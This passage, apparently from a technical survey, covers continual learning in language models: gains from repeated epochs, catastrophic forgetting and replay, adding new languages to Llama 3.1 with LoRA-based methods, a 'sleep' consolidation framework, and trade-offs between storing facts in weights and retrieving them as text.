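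Going beyond a hundred passes doesn't help, because noise in the labels adds an error of about one millionth for each learned direction. With 10,000 directions, these errors add up to 0.01, as much as the missing directions contribute. In general, rereading N samples is as good as fresh data for up to about N^(a/b − 1) passes, provided that a is larger than b and the model has enough parameters. If a equals b, this number is 1 and rereading brings no such gain.

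Yan and colleagues asked how many times larger a dataset must be for one epoch on it to match K epochs on N samples. If the variance is above some fixed level in every direction, the factor is about K, as long as K is far below log N. For much larger K, the factor levels off at a multiple of log N. When all the variances are equal, this limit is (ln N)/4, which is about 3.5 for a million samples and 5.2 for a billion. A learner with more data can therefore reread it more often before the benefit runs out, whereas the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives the same benefit for every size of dataset.

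However, the logarithm appears only because SGD uses a constant step size here, which wastes part of the data in a single pass. With steps that shrink at the right rate, one pass achieves an error within a constant factor of the best possible. With d input variables, a one-pass learner that can store a d × d table wouldn't need the extra epochs, so in this setting rereading makes up for SGD's small memory.

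These theorems apply to language models only by analogy, but experiments are consistent with them. Yan and colleagues pretrained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens and found that the number of epochs at which the benefit of repetition leveled off grew in proportion to log N.

### Forgetting and replay

A developer who updates a finished model usually trains it on new text alone. This training changes weights that also determine the model's answers on older material, and the training loss doesn't penalize damage to those answers. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

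Forgetting can be severe even when the new task is similar to the old ones. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a speech recognition system for 28 languages. After further training on Ukrainian alone, its error rate on Spanish words rose from 4% to 90%, and it often produced Ukrainian in place of other languages. When the researchers mixed in 1,000 old samples per language, the Spanish error rate was only 4.8%, and the system still learned Ukrainian, with an error rate of 18%.

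Replay works because training on old samples restores a penalty for getting old material wrong, which the loss on new data lacks. The worst-case bounds for learning tasks in sequence do not predict how many old samples a real system needs.

Smaller training steps also reduce forgetting, but Marek and colleagues found that learning the new material then takes proportionally more steps. With replay, they could use large steps and still avoid most of the forgetting.

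### Adding a language when the original data is unavailable

Developers who build on someone else's model often have none of its original training data to replay. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, studied this problem with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters and eight supported languages. They added Galician, Swahili or Urdu by training only on about 1.2 billion tokens of text in the new language.

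Owodunni and Kumar compared four methods. The simplest continues training all the weights. Another trains only the first and last layers, along with the parts that convert tokens into numbers and back. The third, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Their method, LayRA, uses LoRA only in the first ten layers and the last two. Earlier research had suggested that the middle layers of such models work mostly in English, so leaving them alone should protect the model's general abilities.

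The table shows accuracy in percent after training on Swahili. The Hindi column comes from a test with three possible answers, where guessing scores 33%. The other columns come from a test with two, where guessing scores 50%.

| Method | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.0 | 81.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 |
| All weights | 72.0 | 57.4 | 34.2 | 66.8 |
| First and last layers only | 83.0 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 66.0 |
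| LoRA | 88.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 66.2 |
| LayRA | 87.0 | 69.6 | 46.8 | 64.6 |

Training all the weights improved the model's Swahili only slightly more than the other methods did, but reduced its Hindi score almost to chance level. With either LoRA or LayRA, the model lost no English performance on this test but dropped more than ten points in Spanish. Owodunni and Kumar conclude that LayRA offers the best balance overall, but its lead over plain LoRA is small and doesn't hold in every test.

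The choice of language also mattered. When Owodunni and Kumar trained all the weights, accuracy in Spanish fell to 70.2% after they added Galician, a close relative, and to 50.2% after they added Urdu. They think Urdu was the hardest of the three languages to add because Llama 3.1 breaks its script into many tiny tokens.

They also added Galician and Swahili one after the other. On the two-choice test, average accuracy across old and new languages was 66.4% in either order, compared with 67.9% when the model learned both languages together. Training a separate copy of the model on each language and then averaging the copies' weights gave 68.1%. This method prevents either language from overwriting the other during training, but the developer has to start from the original model for each new language.

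All of this evidence is experimental, and LoRA doesn't always protect a model from forgetting. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on mathematical text, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary training. They used the same small step size for every method, which may have removed much of LoRA's usual advantage.

### Replay without stored data

A language model can generate text that resembles its training data, so it can supply its own replay samples. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each update and used the copy to generate text. During the update, they penalized the new model whenever its predictions on this text differed from the copy's.

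In one test, a model with two million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when it replayed samples that it had generated itself. The researchers also tried the method while training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model produced passages that looked like pretraining data, including medical abstracts, fairy tales and program code. Replaying these passages almost completely prevented drops in its scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

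Marek and colleagues replayed text from another model's training set. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on this text worked well, but training the model to predict the text made it forget more than with no replay at all. This was probably because the text was new to the model, so learning it was an extra task.

This approach does not need the data that is missing in the Llama 3.1 case. But a model's own samples might not cover all its languages evenly, and neither paper tested whether they do.

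Replay cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained models with six million parameters on English and then on Spanish. A model trained on English for 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English. A model trained for 17,000 tokens per parameter was nearly full, so it could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. Developers train some small models for everyday use on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, which may make them hard to update. The evidence for this limit is experimental, and no theorem gives the number of tokens at which a transformer is full.

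### The sleep framework

Google researchers have proposed a method that adds capacity to a model as it learns. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's life into "wake" phases, in which it takes in new text, and "sleep" phases, in which it reorganizes what it has learned. A Google Research blog post, *The sleep framework* (October 2026), describes the method as a way to keep adding facts to a model with less forgetting.

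The model contains a chain of blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt to recent text but soon overwrite what they learned, while the slow blocks change rarely. In the first part of a phase called sleep, the system unlocks unused parameters in a slower block and trains the enlarged model to imitate its smaller, earlier version. This moves recent knowledge into the new parameters and leaves the old ones in place. In the second part, called dreaming, the model generates its own training data and trains on it, and reinforcement learning trains it to generate data that improves its performance.

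One experiment tested how well the model learns facts. After learning from 200 passages, the model answered 974 questions about them without seeing the text again.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also writes its own training data | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four update rates | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2% |

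Most of the gain comes from dreaming, and the lead over SEAL is three points. These scores don't measure forgetting, and neither do the improvements in mathematics that Behrouz and colleagues report.

They tested retention by having the model learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Neither language was in its pretraining data. With three stages of consolidation, it did nearly as well on both as when it learned each alone. A model that only had the lessons in its prompt lost most of what it had gained, and ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged the ability to translate at least one of the languages.

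This is good evidence that consolidation reduces forgetting, but a sequence of two languages is very short. Each sleep phase also uses up fresh parameters, so the method may postpone the capacity limit found by Marek and colleagues without removing it. The analogy with human sleep inspired the design but doesn't show that the method works.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

Most deployed systems avoid these problems by leaving the weights unchanged, according to *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). These systems store new information as text and add it to the prompt when needed. If there is too much text for the prompt, a retrieval system searches it and adds only the best matches.

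*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches most directly. The study used simulated conversations between an assistant and eight users, with more than a hundred sessions per user, and after every session it tested the assistant on what the user had said. One version of the assistant stored each session in a small LoRA module for that user. To train the module, a copy of the model with notes from the session in its prompt graded the answers of a copy without them, token by token. Another version kept the notes as text and retrieved the five best matches for each question.

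When asked questions right after the relevant session, the version that used its weights answered 59.9% correctly and the retrieval version 47.8%. When they were asked the same questions 80 sessions later, the scores were 32.4% and 40.1%. Retrieval moved ahead after roughly twenty sessions, because its search works equally well on old and new notes.

In this experiment, the training method mattered more than the amount of memory. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material scored only 36.9% on new questions, although it stored the result in the same kind of module. Changing the module's size had almost no effect.

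Fang and colleagues also tried replaying old answers. This helped the model remember old facts, but the model did much worse on facts that had changed, because replay kept training it on the old answers, whether or not they were still true.

It is also harder to detect when a fact is missing if a model stores facts in its weights. A retrieval system can find that no note mentions a user's salary, but a model that relied on its weights tended to make up a salary unless its training had included many examples of declining to answer. Without those examples, its accuracy on questions about unrecorded facts fell from 88% to 1%.

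The best system answered from the weights, checked the answer against the notes, and wrote a new answer from the notes if they didn't support the first one.

| Type of question, asked right after the session | Retrieval | Weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 33.8% | 54.3% | 59.2% |
| Facts that had changed | 26.6% | 29.8% | 35.1% |
| Questions that conflict with the record | 58.6% | 76.0% | 66.1% |
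| Facts never recorded | 89.1% | 81.7% | 99.4% |
| All questions | 47.8% | 59.9% | 66.1% |

The advantage of weights may be smaller for the large models that companies use. The advantage over putting the extracted notes straight into the prompt was 9.4 points for a model with four billion parameters but only 1.2 points for one with 27 billion. On a second set of conversations, the two methods were practically equal, at 46.9% and 46.4%.

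A model can recall facts much less reliably from a quick update to its weights than from its prompt. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested the same 100 facts both ways. The model recalled 80% of them when they were in its prompt and 30% when gradient steps had written them into its weights. In another test, a model updated its weights on a whole document and then answered questions with only the last 2,000 tokens in view. The updates recovered practically none of the accuracy it had lost by not seeing the rest.

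Training the weights takes a lot of resources, but each later question then needs only a short prompt, so the savings depend on how often people ask about the same material. Fang and colleagues estimate that training breaks even after about 600 questions if the alternative is to put the whole history into every prompt, and after on the order of 100,000 if the alternative is retrieval. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) attributes the difference to prompt length. A prompt that includes every note grows in proportion to the history, whereas one that includes a fixed number of retrieved notes stays the same length.

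Text stored outside the model is also easier to manage, because people can read it, correct it and move it to another model. *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that storing information in weights makes it harder to trace an answer to its source or to delete a particular item. This matters when a user asks a company to erase personal data.

The memory bounds do not rule out such systems. Files that a learner writes for itself count as part of its memory, so a small model with a large archive has a large memory. If the archive is a fixed dataset that the model can only read, it is read-only storage, where the known lower bounds are much weaker. In either case, the system is limited by how much of the archive it can use for one answer. Five retrieved notes are enough to find someone's address, but not to reveal a pattern that emerges only from thousands of records, just as five equations do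 not determine a hidden string of a thousand bits. To find such a pattern, the system has to read through the archive with a method that combines the records, or train on them.
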